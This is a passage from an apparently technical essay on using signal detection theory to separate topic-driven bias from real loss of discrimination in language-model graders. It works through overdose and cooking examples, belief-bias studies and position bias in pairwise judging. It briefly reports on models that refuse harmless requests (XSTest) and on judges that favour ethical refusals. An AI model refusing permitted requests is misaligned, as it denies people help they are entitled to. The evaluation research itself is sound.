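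Cross-topic AUC can miss a considerable shift in scores on one topic if the grader separates signal from noise so well that the shift doesn't put items in the wrong order. Borkan and colleagues found that all three AUCs stayed at .99 or above in a simulation of such a shift, so they also compare harmless texts directly with other harmless texts. For the word "bisexual", the cross-topic AUC for false alarms was .97, yet a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a harmless sentence without it about 85% of the time. In the running example, the tester would compare correct overdose replies with correct cooking replies.

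### What contrast sets such as XSTest can show

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was designed to find models that refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe questions to contrast with them. A tester could instead ask a grader whether each question is harmful, treat the safe questions as noise items and the unsafe ones as signal items, and calculate d′ and c from the answers.

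The results would mostly describe how the grader handles alarming vocabulary. XSTest has no matching questions without such vocabulary to serve as a neutral comparison. Its edits also often change the topic along with the property. Changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person" keeps the verb but shifts the topic from computing to murder, so a grader that reacted only to the topic would get both right.

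Some of the ten types of safe question are more useful because they are still about a sensitive topic. They include requests for definitions, such as "What is LSD?", and questions about historical events. However, each type has only 25 questions. The unsafe questions are deliberately obvious, and Röttger and colleagues intended them mainly as a check on the results for the safe ones. A high hit rate would therefore be weak evidence that a grader can spot subtle harm. Gardner and colleagues describe a similar limit for all contrast sets, which can show that a model makes mistakes near the tested examples but can't confirm that it is right in general.

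### When the property is harmfulness

Harmful texts on neutral topics are uncommon, so topic and harm will be confounded in a random sample of real texts. In the real comments that Borkan and colleagues studied, 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The tester has to select or write items to fill in the rarer combinations of topic and harm.

A reply about cooking can be harmful if, for example, it recommends keeping homemade garlic oil at room temperature for weeks, which risks botulism. But this is a different kind of harm from explaining how to poison someone. If the harmful replies on the neutral topic are all bad advice and those on the sensitive topic are all overt harms, a grader that is poor at recognising bad advice will seem to be affected by the topic.

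A narrower property makes the cells more comparable. The tester could ask whether following the advice would endanger someone, and contrast the garlic oil with a reply that says to let an unconscious person sleep off an overdose. Both topics also have plenty of safe advice. But the results would apply only to dangerous advice, not to threats or instructions for violence.

If the cell for harmful texts on neutral topics has to stay empty, the other three still give d′ on the sensitive topic and the difference in false alarms between topics. These are enough to distinguish the shifted grader, whose d′ on overdose is 2.05, from the impaired grader, whose d′ is 0, but not to distinguish the impaired grader from the topic reporter. Without harmful cooking replies, the tester can't know whether a grader that fails on overdose could detect harm on any other topic.

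For any kind of harm, the tester can also vary severity within each sensitive category, using separate labels for category and severity like those in Alloula and colleagues' datasets. The category is then the topic and severity is the property, so the tester can calculate d′ for each category. The labels still depend on human judgments of severity, so labellers may still share the grader's aversion.

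The tester could also replace harmfulness with an unrelated property, as in Alloula and colleagues' test with ball sports. The grader then judges whether a text mentions a ball sport, and ordinary danger serves as the sensitive topic. All four cells are easy to fill, as long as the tester includes dangerous texts that mention a ball sport. This version would measure how much danger interferes with a simple judgment, but not how well the grader detects harm.

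## Can the theory tell a biased answer from biased evidence?

Suppose a tester crosses the property with the topic, matches the difficulty of the errors, and finds the same d′ on cooking and overdose but a lower c on overdose. The grader may require less evidence to report an error on overdose, or overdose replies may produce more evidence of error whether or not they contain one. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that either explanation could produce this result.

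### Why the two causes give identical rates

Take grader A, whose d′ is 1.68 on both kinds of topic. Put its average correct reply on a neutral topic at zero, so that its average wrong reply is at d = 1.68 and its threshold t is at 0.84. Now suppose that a sensitive topic adds an amount b to the evidence from every reply. The rates become:

FA = Φ(b − t)

H = Φ(d + b − t)

Converting them back to the two measures gives:

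d′ = z(H) − z(FA) = d

c = t − b − d/2

The topic's contribution cancels out of d′ and enters c only through the difference t − b. Adding 0.80 to the evidence therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.80. Either change gives a hit rate of .95, a false-alarm rate of .48 and a c of −0.80. Raising the threshold by 0.50 while the evidence rises by 1.30 gives the same three values. In that case the grader would apply a stricter standard to sensitive topics and still flag almost half of the correct replies.

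Ratings can't distinguish biased evidence from a biased answer, because adding b to the evidence for every reply has the same effect as subtracting b from every cut-point. The log-odds of a yes can't distinguish them either. In this theory they reflect how far the evidence lies above the threshold, so they could rise because the evidence is stronger or because the threshold is lower.

The distinction between a biased answer and biased evidence may depend partly on how we describe the grader mathematically. If a grader has learned that replies about overdoses contain more errors, it should start from higher odds of an error when grading one. The description can either add those odds to the evidence or subtract them from the threshold.

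Raising the cut-off by 0.80 on sensitive topics corrects a uniform shift in either the evidence or the grader's cut-off, so a tester who only wants better verdicts doesn't need to know which one shifted. The cause matters more when a task uses the same evidence without a yes/no cut-off. For example, a grader whose evidence of error is inflated on sensitive topics would too often pick an overdose reply over a cooking reply as the one more likely to contain an error. Mixed-topic pairs can therefore partly distinguish the two causes.

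### An illusion that changes c

Witt and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outward than if they point inward. They simulated ten observers who judged whether lines of 5 cm and 7 cm were long or short. The threshold for answering "long" stayed at 6 cm, and the tails changed only the perceived length, by about 13%. In the simulated answers, c nevertheless changed, while d′ did not. A second simulation, which changed the threshold but not the perceived length, produced similar values.

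The paper's diagrams show both distributions moving by 0.8 cm. With the simulation's standard deviation of 1.2 cm, c is −0.67 for outward tails and +0.67 for inward ones, and d′ is 1.67 for both. d′ stays the same only because both lines shift by the same amount. If outward tails stretched each line by 13% of its length, the 2 cm gap would grow to 2.26 cm and d′ would rise to 1.88. Similarly, a topic that amplified a grader's evidence, instead of adding a constant to it, would change d′.

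A real illusion shows the same pattern. When two beeps accompany a single flash of light, people often report two flashes. Using published accuracy figures, Witt and colleagues estimated a d′ of about 0.83 with one beep and 0.73 with two. Their formula for c omits the usual factor of −½. With that factor restored, c is 0.62 with one beep and −1.04 with two. A negative c means a lean toward reporting two flashes. Most of the difference is in c, even though Witt and colleagues find other experiments convincing evidence that the beeps change what people see.

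They allow one exception. If nothing is present on noise trials, a perceptual bias has nothing to distort there, so it moves only the signal distribution and changes d′. A grading test has no such trials, because a correct reply about overdose is still about overdose. (Even with empty noise trials, c would be an imperfect guide to the threshold, since it is measured from a midpoint that moves by half of any change in d′. The false-alarm rate would be a better guide.)

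### Aversion that varies from text to text

A topic is unlikely to add exactly the same amount to every reply. A reply about how to store naloxone is probably less alarming than one about lethal doses. Suppose that the added amount varies with a standard deviation of v and is unrelated to whether the reply contains an error. Independent variances add up, so:

d′ = d / √(1 + v²)

If the aversion varies as much as the ordinary evidence, v is 1 and d′ falls from 1.68 to 1.19. The grader encodes errors as well as before, but its verdicts mix that information with something irrelevant. If a tester could measure the aversion to each text and subtract it, d′ would return to 1.68. (This is one reason to look for the two quantities separately in a model's internal states.)

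Aversion may also depend on the property being judged. A wrong overdose reply could be more alarming than a correct one because following it might kill someone. The aversion would then serve as extra evidence of an error and inflate d′. The table shows how these possibilities would affect grader A if its threshold never moved. v is 1 where the aversion varies.

| What the topic adds to the evidence | H | FA | d′ | c |
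|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .80 | .20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| 0.80 to every reply | .95 | .48 | 1.68 | −0.80 |
| 0.80 on average, but varying between replies | .88 | .49 | 1.19 | −0.57 |
| 0.80 to correct replies and 1.50 to wrong ones | .99 | .48 | 2.38 | −1.15 |
| 0.80 and 1.50 on average, but varying between replies | .95 | .49 | 1.69 | −0.81 |

The second and last rows are almost identical, but in the last row the extra variation hides some of the grader's ability and the link between alarm and error offsets that loss. An unchanged d′ still supports a uniform topic shift, because the alternative requires two separate effects to cancel almost exactly.

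A lower d′ is harder to interpret, since it doesn't prove that the grader can no longer detect errors. The size of the fall provides some information, because the aversion would have to vary about 2.6 times as much as the ordinary evidence to bring d′ down to grader B's 0.61, and no finite amount of unrelated variation could reduce d′ to zero. A rating-scale test might not expose the extra variation, because the slope of the ROC curve stays at 1 if that variation is equally large among correct and wrong replies.

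### The dispute over belief bias

Psychologists who study belief bias in logic problems have argued about the same ambiguity. Trippas and colleagues report that in the 1983 study that popularised crossing validity with believability, people accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones. Under the equal-variance model, these rates give a d′ of 0 for believable conclusions and 1.30 for unbelievable ones. Most theories accordingly predicted that people would distinguish valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusions were unbelievable.

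Dubé, Rotello and Heit (2010) collected confidence ratings and plotted ROC curves. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell along a single curve, with the believable ones further toward the top right. They concluded that believability changes people's response criterion but not their accuracy.

Trippas and colleagues later analysed 22 studies with 993 participants. Discrimination (d_a) was .62 for believable conclusions and .67 for unbelievable ones, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. So the overall result of Dubé, Rotello and Heit held up, though there may be exceptions for some people and problems.

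Their interpretation was less secure because, as Klauer and Kellen and later Singmann and Kellen pointed out, a believable conclusion might make every argument seem stronger, valid or not. Trippas and colleagues agree that the model can't exclude this, and they avoid calling the effect response bias. Their paper shows that a single coefficient captures the effect of believability. Researchers can read that coefficient as a shift in the criterion or in both distributions.

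Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate the two explanations by changing who saw which arguments. In one experiment, 38 people judged a mixture of arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the other, 40 people judged only the believable kind and 39 judged only the unbelievable kind. They reasoned that each of the last two groups would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, so if believability changed how strong arguments seemed, the difference between the groups should disappear.

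| Experiment | Conclusions | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed arguments | Believable | .83 | .56 |
| Mixed arguments | Unbelievable | .71 | .37 |
| Separate groups | Believable | .82 | .58 |
| Separate groups | Unbelievable | .75 | .34 |

The difference persisted, and Stephens and colleagues took this as support for response bias. They gave the later journal version, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), the title *Belief bias is response bias*. (The average rates for the separate groups give a d′ of 0.71 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones, so the claim that discrimination was equal depends on the model that they fitted to the ratings.)

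This test works only if people adjust their thresholds to the arguments they see. All the participants first practised on two valid and two invalid arguments with abstract content, which may have given both groups the same standard. If they kept that standard, believable arguments that seemed stronger would still have received more "valid" verdicts. Stephens and colleagues found that a model with shifted argument strength fitted the data from the mixed experiment acceptably.

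The same test would be even less informative for a language model grader, which often reads each reply in a fresh conversation. It then has no earlier overdose replies to adjust to, so there is no reason to expect inflated evidence to stop affecting its grades when a tester presents the topics separately.

### Belief bias in language models

Language models show a similar bias. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave models arguments that crossed validity with the plausibility of the conclusion. These are the results for two models that answered without reasoning first, converted from the published accuracies:

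| Model | Conclusion | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Plausible | 1.00 | .33 | 2.93 | −1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Implausible | .61 | .02 | 2.34 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-14B | Plausible | .97 | .09 | 3.26 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | Implausible | .61 | .03 | 2.17 | 0.81 |

(In the first row, the perfect hit rate is counted as half a miss in 75 arguments.) A plausible conclusion lowered c by 1.90 for Qwen2.5-32B and by 1.11 for Qwen3-14B. It also raised d′ by about one standard error for Qwen2.5-32B and about two and a half for Qwen3-14B. The clearest effect is therefore a shift toward answering "valid", but Qwen3-14B may also have discriminated better when the conclusion was plausible.

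Reasoning before answering greatly reduced the bias. The average gap in "valid" verdicts between plausible and implausible conclusions fell from 35 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to 1 for Qwen3-14B. This doesn't show whether the original bias was in the evidence or in the rule for turning it into a verdict, since reasoning could improve either.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also intervened inside the models and found that changing the internal activity associated with calling a statement true could flip a model's verdict on whether an argument was valid. It looks as if plausibility biases the evidence, but they measured the activity just before the answer, and the intervention worked mainly in the models' later layers. Part of the overlap between the activity for "true" and "valid" could therefore come from preparing similar answers. The activity for "harmless" overlapped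 much less with that for "valid", which makes a general preference for positive answers a less likely explanation. However, this difference could also arise because "true" is closer in meaning to "valid" than "harmless" is.

### Adding a second dimension

General recognition theory extends signal detection theory to items that vary in two or more ways. In place of a single number, each reply produces a point with two coordinates. For the running example, these could be x, the evidence that the reply contains an error, and y, how sensitive its content appears. Soto, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Testing separability and independence of perceptual dimensions with general recognition theory*, explain three properties that a researcher can test for. Applied to a grader, they are:

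- **Perceptual independence:** among replies of one kind, such as wrong replies about overdose, x and y are unrelated.
- **Perceptual separability:** the distribution of x is the same on both topics, for correct replies and for wrong ones.
- **Decisional separability:** the grader uses the same threshold for x whatever the value of y.

Inflated evidence on overdose violates perceptual separability, while a lower threshold on overdose violates decisional separability. The theory defines both explanations precisely, but we often can't use it to determine which one is right.

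In the most common experiment, participants see one of four kinds of item, such as a happy or sad face that is male or female, and identify both features. A table of four items by four responses records their mistakes. In a simulated example from Soto and colleagues, d′ for emotion was 0.84 for one gender and 1.74 for the other, and c also differed. The analysis indicated that the perception of emotion depended on gender, but it couldn't determine whether the decision rule did too.

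The method would also be hard to apply to graders because it gets its information from mistakes, and a grader would rarely mistake a cooking reply for one about overdose. Soto and colleagues advise researchers to exclude people who make almost no mistakes.

Silbert and Thomas (2016), in *Identifiability and testability in GRT with Individual Differences*, explain why better data wouldn't be enough. Suppose a grader requires less evidence of an error as the content becomes more sensitive, and says yes whenever:

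x > t − ky

We can now define a new evidence variable, x′ = x + ky. The rule becomes x′ > t, where the threshold t is fixed. Every reply gets the same verdict as before, but x′ is higher on overdose because y is higher there. The same grader now appears to have biased evidence and an unbiased threshold.

Silbert and Thomas proved a general version of this in 2013. In the standard model with two levels of each feature, rotating and skewing the coordinates can turn any straight, tilted boundaries into fixed thresholds without changing the predicted responses. The reverse isn't always possible, so some shifts in evidence can't be redescribed as a change in the decision rule.

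The change of coordinates can lower d′ just as varying aversion does. If k is 1 and y varies among overdose replies as much as x does, independently of x, then x′ has twice the variance of x. The grader's d′ then falls from 1.68 to 1.19, as in the earlier calculation. A decision rule that takes sensitivity into account can therefore lower d′ even when x carries as much information about errors as before.

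One proposed solution is to analyse many people together, assuming that they share the same perceptual structure and differ mainly in attention and decision rules. Silbert and Thomas prove that this analysis is equivalent to one in which everyone has fixed thresholds and people's perceptions differ, so the data from such experiments can't test the shared-perception assumption.

That assumption would be hard to defend for graders from different developers, which differ in their training and abilities. It is more plausible for one grader under several prompts, although a prompt could also change the evidence. Silbert and Thomas recommend that researchers typically assume fixed thresholds. Under that convention, a topic shift will appear in the model as a change in the evidence, because the researcher has already ruled out a shift in the thresholds.

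### Do confidence and response time settle the question?

Psychologists have also looked for signs of perceptual bias in how quickly and confidently people respond. Chen and Rahnev, in *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, tested two proposed signs. The first comes from the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. A bias in where the accumulation starts is supposed to be cognitive, while a bias in its rate is supposed to be perceptual. The second sign is a shift in the stimulus at which people are least confident and slowest to respond, which is also supposed to indicate a perceptual effect.

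In three experiments, 85 participants saw numbers such as 138 and judged whether each came from a distribution with an average of 120 or one with an average of 140. Before each number, a cue could indicate that one distribution was three times as likely, or that a correct answer for it would earn three or five times as much. The cues could change people's judgments about where a number came from, but not their perception of the number itself.

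Both supposed signs of a perceptual effect appeared anyway. Cues about likelihood and cues about rewards each biased both the rate of evidence accumulation and its starting point. In the first experiment, confidence was lowest at about 109 when the cue indicated that the higher distribution was more likely, and at about 144 when it indicated the lower one. The response-time results were weaker, with a significant shift in only one of four analyses.

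The shift in confidence can be explained without any change in perception. Both distributions had a standard deviation of 20, and with equal odds, a value of 130 was equally likely to have come from either. When one distribution is three times as likely, that point moves by 20 × ln 3, or about 22, to 108 or 152. People who used the cue sensibly should therefore have been least certain near those values. Rewards don't change which answer is more likely to be correct, yet they also moved the point of lowest confidence, by a smaller amount.

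Chen and Rahnev still see some use for the second test, arguing that the effect is very unlikely to be perceptual if the point of lowest confidence doesn't move. A tester could try this with a grader by varying the size of an error, such as how far a stated quantity is from the correct one. If the grader said yes more often on overdose but was least confident at the same error size on both topics, that would count against the explanation that the topic inflated the evidence. If the point moved, the result would be inconclusive.

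They also describe two methods that go beyond yes/no or either/or judgments. One compares cues shown before and after the stimulus, since a later cue can't change how a person originally saw it. A tester could similarly put a note about a reply's source before or after the reply. Most language models process text from left to right, so a later note can't change how the model processed the reply, though it can affect how the model uses that information. This works only for context the tester can move, which usually excludes the reply's topic because it is part of the reply.

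In the other method, people reproduce what they saw. In an experiment that Chen and Rahnev cite, people redrew a line from memory. The Müller-Lyer illusion distorted their drawings, but information about likelihoods and rewards did not. The closest equivalent for a grader may be to ask it to correct each reply. If the grader flags an accurate overdose reply but returns it unchanged, a low threshold seems more likely than false evidence of an error. If it replaces a true statement about naloxone with a false one, the problem probably goes beyond the threshold. The tester would need to compare its corrections with those it makes to accurate cooking replies, because asking for corrections may encourage unnecessary changes.

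## Do pairwise comparisons remove the bias?

A cautious person may deny seeing a very dim light every time it flashes, yet still point to the correct half of the screen when made to choose. In forced-choice grading, the grader likewise sees two replies, only one of which has an error, and must say which one it is. It can't say yes to both, so a general readiness to say yes no longer affects the result.

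An unbiased grader picks whichever reply produces more evidence of error. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives Thurstone's formula for such choices, where μ is the average evidence and σ its standard deviation:

P(correct) = Φ[(μ_signal − μ_noise) / √(σ²_signal + σ²_noise)]

When both standard deviations are 1, this becomes:

P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

This is also the formula for AUC, so the expected shares of correct choices match the earlier AUCs: 88% for grader A, and 67% for grader B on sensitive topics. Unequal variation matters less in a pairwise comparison than in a yes/no test. The earlier grader whose d′ fell from 1.25 to 0.88 when only its threshold moved would choose correctly 79% of the time on both topics.

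### Two replies on the same topic

If a sensitive topic adds the same amount to the evidence from both replies, the difference in evidence doesn't change. Grader A should therefore be right 88% of the time on both cooking pairs and overdose pairs. A lower score on overdose pairs would suggest a real loss of discrimination, though it could have other causes.

Aversion that varies from reply to reply would cut accuracy on overdose pairs to 80% if it varied as much as the ordinary evidence. Minimal pairs reduce this problem because the two versions share nearly all of their wording. They also make the task easier. If half of the variation in evidence comes from shared wording, that half cancels and grader A is right 95% of the time. A tester should therefore use the same kind of pair on both topics, and shouldn't expect the d′ from minimal pairs to match the d′ from a yes/no test.

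Pairwise comparison also doesn't cancel a preference for a cautious style if only one of the replies has that style. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that language model judges rated refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than human users did, but found no such gap for refusals on technical grounds. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), by contrast, the judge tended to favour the answer that complied when human annotators disagreed about whether refusing or complying was better. The direction of the preference may therefore depend on the judge and the items, but two replies to the same sensitive request can still differ in how cautious they are.

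The grader may also judge each reply separately instead of comparing the two directly. Suppose it decides whether each reply contains an error, picks the flagged reply if there is only one, and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is then ½(1 + H − FA). With grader A's rates, that is 80% on cooking and 73% on overdose. Since d′ is the same on both, the difference comes from the yes/no threshold, which the pairwise task was supposed to remove.

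### Pairs that mix topics

A uniform topic shift cancels out when both items in a pair are on the same topic, so the tester needs mixed-topic pairs to find it. The table shows what grader A would do in two cases, assuming it compares the evidence directly. In the first, the sensitive topic lowers grader A's yes/no threshold. In the second, the topic adds 0.80 to the evidence.

| Pair | Only the threshold moved | Topic adds 0.80 to the evidence |
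|---|---|---|
| Both cooking, one wrong | 88% correct | 88% correct |
| Both overdose, one wrong | 88% correct | 88% correct |
| Wrong overdose, correct cooking | 88% correct | 96% correct |
| Wrong cooking, correct overdose | 88% correct | 73% correct |
| Both correct, one on each topic | Picks overdose 50% of the time | Picks overdose 71% of the time |

If we convert the two mixed accuracies to z-scores, their sum divided by √2 is d′, and their difference divided by √2 is the topic's contribution, which is 0.80 here.

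The last row has a precedent in research on hearing. In *The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination*, listeners compared two musical intervals. On some trials the intervals were equal, but one used an instrument's sound and the other a pure tone. Neither answer was correct on these trials, so the share of choices that went to the instrument measured a preference for that kind of sound.

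### A gap doesn't show where the bias enters

A grader could produce the 96% and 73% without any inflated evidence. It might weigh both replies fairly and then add 0.80 in favor of choosing the overdose reply, which would lead to the same choices as inflated evidence. The grader that judges each reply separately would also show a gap, of 88% against 66%, purely because its threshold is lower on overdose. Mixed pairs therefore show that topic affects the grader's choices, but not whether it changes the evidence or the decision based on that evidence.

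Reversing the question can help show whether a bias is sensory or decisional. In *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019) had people judge whether a tilted pattern pointed up or down relative to an imagined reference. Moving the reference from the right to the left reversed which answer went with which tilt. People whose perception was biased switched keys, while people who favoured one key kept pressing it. Of 32 participants, 30 had a sensory bias and 15 had a decisional one.

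The tester could ask the grader which reply contains an error and, in a separate conversation, which reply is more accurate. When both replies are correct, a grader with inflated evidence of an error in the overdose reply would name that reply 71% of the time for the first question and 29% for the second. If the grader instead had a habit of naming the overdose reply, it would do so 71% of the time for both questions.

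But a habit of blaming the overdose reply when in doubt would produce the same results as inflated evidence. Linares and colleagues faced a similar objection, that people might favour "clockwise" rather than a particular key. They added a task in which people said only whether the pattern was aligned with the reference, and the estimates of sensory bias from the two tasks agreed closely (correlation .81). A tester could similarly vary the size of the errors and ask the judge whether two replies are equally inaccurate. If the evidence on overdose is inflated, "equal" should be most common when the cooking reply has the larger error.

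Comparison may also create a topic effect that hardly exists when the grader reads one text at a time. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer a grader had rated lower and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the grader's preferences in direct comparisons but only 9% when it scored each answer separately. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that direct comparison strengthens preferences for wordiness and an authoritative tone. In a mixed pair, the topic is probably the most conspicuous difference between the replies, so the gap could overstate the effect of topic on ordinary yes/no grading.

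### Preferences for a slot

Forced choice also introduces its own bias, a preference for the first or the second text. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, describe how this bias affects people's accuracy, which rises when the signal is in the favoured position and falls when it is in the other. For grader A, a preference of 0.80 for the first position would give 96% accuracy when the signal comes first and 73% when it comes second, the same figures as the topic effect. If the tester always put the overdose reply first, they could not tell the position effect from the topic effect. Each pair should therefore appear in both orders.

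The size of this bias varies widely. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second text in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, picking the second in both orders for 68 pairs and the first for 38. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order within 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them, and Llama 3 8B on 76%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertising, the average rate of inconsistent verdicts across eight judges was 31%.

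These inconsistency rates depend on both slot preference and how hard the pairs are to tell apart. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that position bias was more noticeable when the competing models were close in quality, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that this makes inconsistency a poor proxy for a judge's quality. The theory predicts the same pattern, with a slot preference of 0.80 making verdicts depend on order in 23% of pairs if d′ is 1.68 and in 39% if d′ is 0.61. A grader that was more inconsistent on overdose might have a stronger slot preference there, or might just detect those errors less reliably.

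Averaging over the two orders removes the advantage of either slot, but it doesn't restore the accuracy lost to slot preference. Suppose grader A has no slot preference on cooking but has a preference of 2.0 on overdose, perhaps because it reads alarming text less carefully. On overdose, it is right 99.5% of the time in one order and 41% in the other. The average is 70%, which a tester would convert to a d′ of 0.75 instead of the true 1.68.

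*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. It estimates how strongly each judge responds to differences in quality, and finds that ignoring position multiplies the estimate by about 1 − D², even when both orders are equally common. D is the share of choices for the first slot minus the share for the second when two answers are equally good. A judge that picks the first of two such answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its estimate falls to about 36% of the true value. Across 15 judges, the observed shrinkage closely matched this formula.

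The correction has limits. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first answer more than 99% of the time, and its estimated response to quality on held-out prompts was still zero after the correction. When position determines nearly every verdict, few verdicts remain from which to estimate whether the judge can tell the answers apart.

For forced choice, the tester can treat "first" as a yes. Choosing the first reply is a hit if that reply has the error and a false alarm if the second one does. Then:

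d′ = [z(H) − z(FA)] / √2

With the 0.80 slot preference, H is .96 and FA is .27, and the formula again gives 1.68. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), in which people judged which of two answers came from an AI, codes its data this way but doesn't divide by √2. Its values are therefore about 1.4 times what they would be on the scale of a yes/no test.

### Stable preferences and empty ones

A tester can also check each pair separately to see whether the grader picks the same text in both orders, which means it is responding to the content, or the same slot, which means it is responding to the position. Usami and colleagues did this in an exploratory study with 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. The graders could call a tie, which was the correct verdict for every pair.

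| Grader | Same text both times | Same slot both times | Tie in one order only | Tie both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama and Qwen2.5 14B almost never called a tie, so their overall rates of false preference were nearly identical. But Llama chose by position, while Qwen2.5 14B often preferred the same wording in both orders. When two correct replies cover different topics, choosing the overdose reply in both orders would suggest a topic effect rather than a position effect.

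Usami and colleagues' main test used an even simpler null pair, two copies of the same answer. They call a preference between exact duplicates "dark current", after the current that a light sensor produces in darkness. They selected 102 items from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for judges, 17 from each of six categories, including safety and factual accuracy. For each item, the grader compared the benchmark's preferred answer with an identical copy, to test for false preferences, and, separately, with a rejected answer of similar length, to test for real ones.

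Two graders judged every item under two prompts. Under the neutral prompt, they were to pick the better answer but could declare a tie if the answers were substantially equivalent. Under the strict prompt, they could pick an answer only if it had a material advantage. Success on the signal pairs meant picking the preferred answer, so a tie counted as a failure. The lower bound of a one-sided 95% interval for the success rate had to be at least .75.

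| Grader and prompt | Preferences between duplicates | Success on signal pairs | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | .824 | .779 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, strict | 0 of 102 | .588 | .539 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | .873 | .833 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, strict | 0 of 102 | .794 | .745 |

All four combinations passed the duplicate test, with an upper bound of 2.9% on the rate of false preferences. But neither grader reached the required success rate under the strict prompt, though Qwen3.6 missed it by only .005. A tester who used only duplicates would have accepted all four combinations.

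Strict prompts don't seem to cause these failures in general. When Usami and colleagues gave the same items to Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, both models reached the required success rate under both prompts. The problem this time occurred under a neutral prompt, where gpt-oss-120b twice preferred one of two identical answers. That is a rate of only 2%, but its upper bound was 6%, above the study's limit of 5%.

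Duplicates are also an easy test. Two identical texts should produce the same evidence, so a judge that is even slightly willing to call a tie will pass. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study of safety judgments, GPT-4o showed no net preference for either slot when the two responses were copies, but when they came from different models, changing the order moved a model's win rate by 15 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku had a net preference of 11 points with copies, and changing the order of different models' responses moved the win rate by 29 points. A duplicate test also can't detect a judge's aversion to a topic, because both copies have the same topic.

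### Why ties bring a threshold back

A grader that may call a tie has to decide how large a difference justifies a choice. This margin works like the threshold in a yes/no task. Lesmes and colleagues make the equivalent point about yes/no tasks, where adding a "not sure" answer requires two criteria instead of one. The table shows grader A's verdicts at three margins, assuming no slot preference. The last column is for two different texts that are equally good.

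| Difference needed for a choice | Correct choice | Wrong choice | Tie | False preference between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 68% | 3% | 29% | 48% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.5% | 58% | 16% |

A wider margin removes false preferences, but it also removes real ones, because some true differences are small. d′ is 1.68 in every row, so a grader that used a margin of 1 on cooking and 2 on overdose would discriminate equally well on both, but its success would drop from 68% on cooking to 41% on overdose.

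Qwen2.5 32B behaved much like this in Usami and colleagues' exploratory study. The strict prompt cut false preferences between equally good answers from 26% to zero, but it also cut correct choices on the smallest real differences from 94% to 50%, and the model called the missed pairs ties. Under the model behind the table, a change in the margin alone would reduce false preferences to under 1%. That fits the result, but so would a modest loss of discrimination. In an earlier version, Usami and colleagues claimed that the prompt changed the criterion without such a loss. They withdrew the claim because two prompts and so few signal conditions were not enough to establish it.

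The main test shows why counting ties separately helps. Over 204 verdicts on signal pairs, the strict prompt raised Qwen2.5's ties from 1 to 67 and cut its wrong choices from 35 to 16, as a wider margin would. But its success rate also came to depend heavily on order, at .46 in one order and .72 in the other, and a wider margin alone wouldn't explain that. For Qwen3.6, ties rose from 3 to 14, but wrong choices also rose, from 23 to 28. A wider margin can't add wrong choices, although an increase of five could easily be chance.

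Allowing ties doesn't guarantee that a grader will use them. Tripathi and colleagues gave four models pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. The models called a tie on only 2% to 7% of the pairs, yet gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time when they scored them separately on a seven-point scale, which may hide some small differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two judges also kept picking winners between answers whose average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10.

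*Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) notes that allowing a "no preference" answer in listening tests tends to make results more precise, but that its effects are still under debate. For measuring discrimination in a grader, it seems better to forbid ties and present each pair in both orders, because the grader then can't vary by topic how much better one reply must seem before it picks a winner. If the grader will be allowed to call ties in real use, the tester also needs a version of the test that allows them, with pairs of different but equally good replies on each topic to show how wide this margin is.

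## What changes when the instructions or the definition change?

A tester can also keep the items fixed and change the prompt. An instruction such as "say yes only if you are sure" should make a grader less willing to report errors without making errors easier or harder to spot. According to the theory, it should therefore change c but not d′, just as a stated base rate should.

Suppose that this instruction raises grader A's threshold by 0.50 on cooking. The table shows two things that could happen on overdose.

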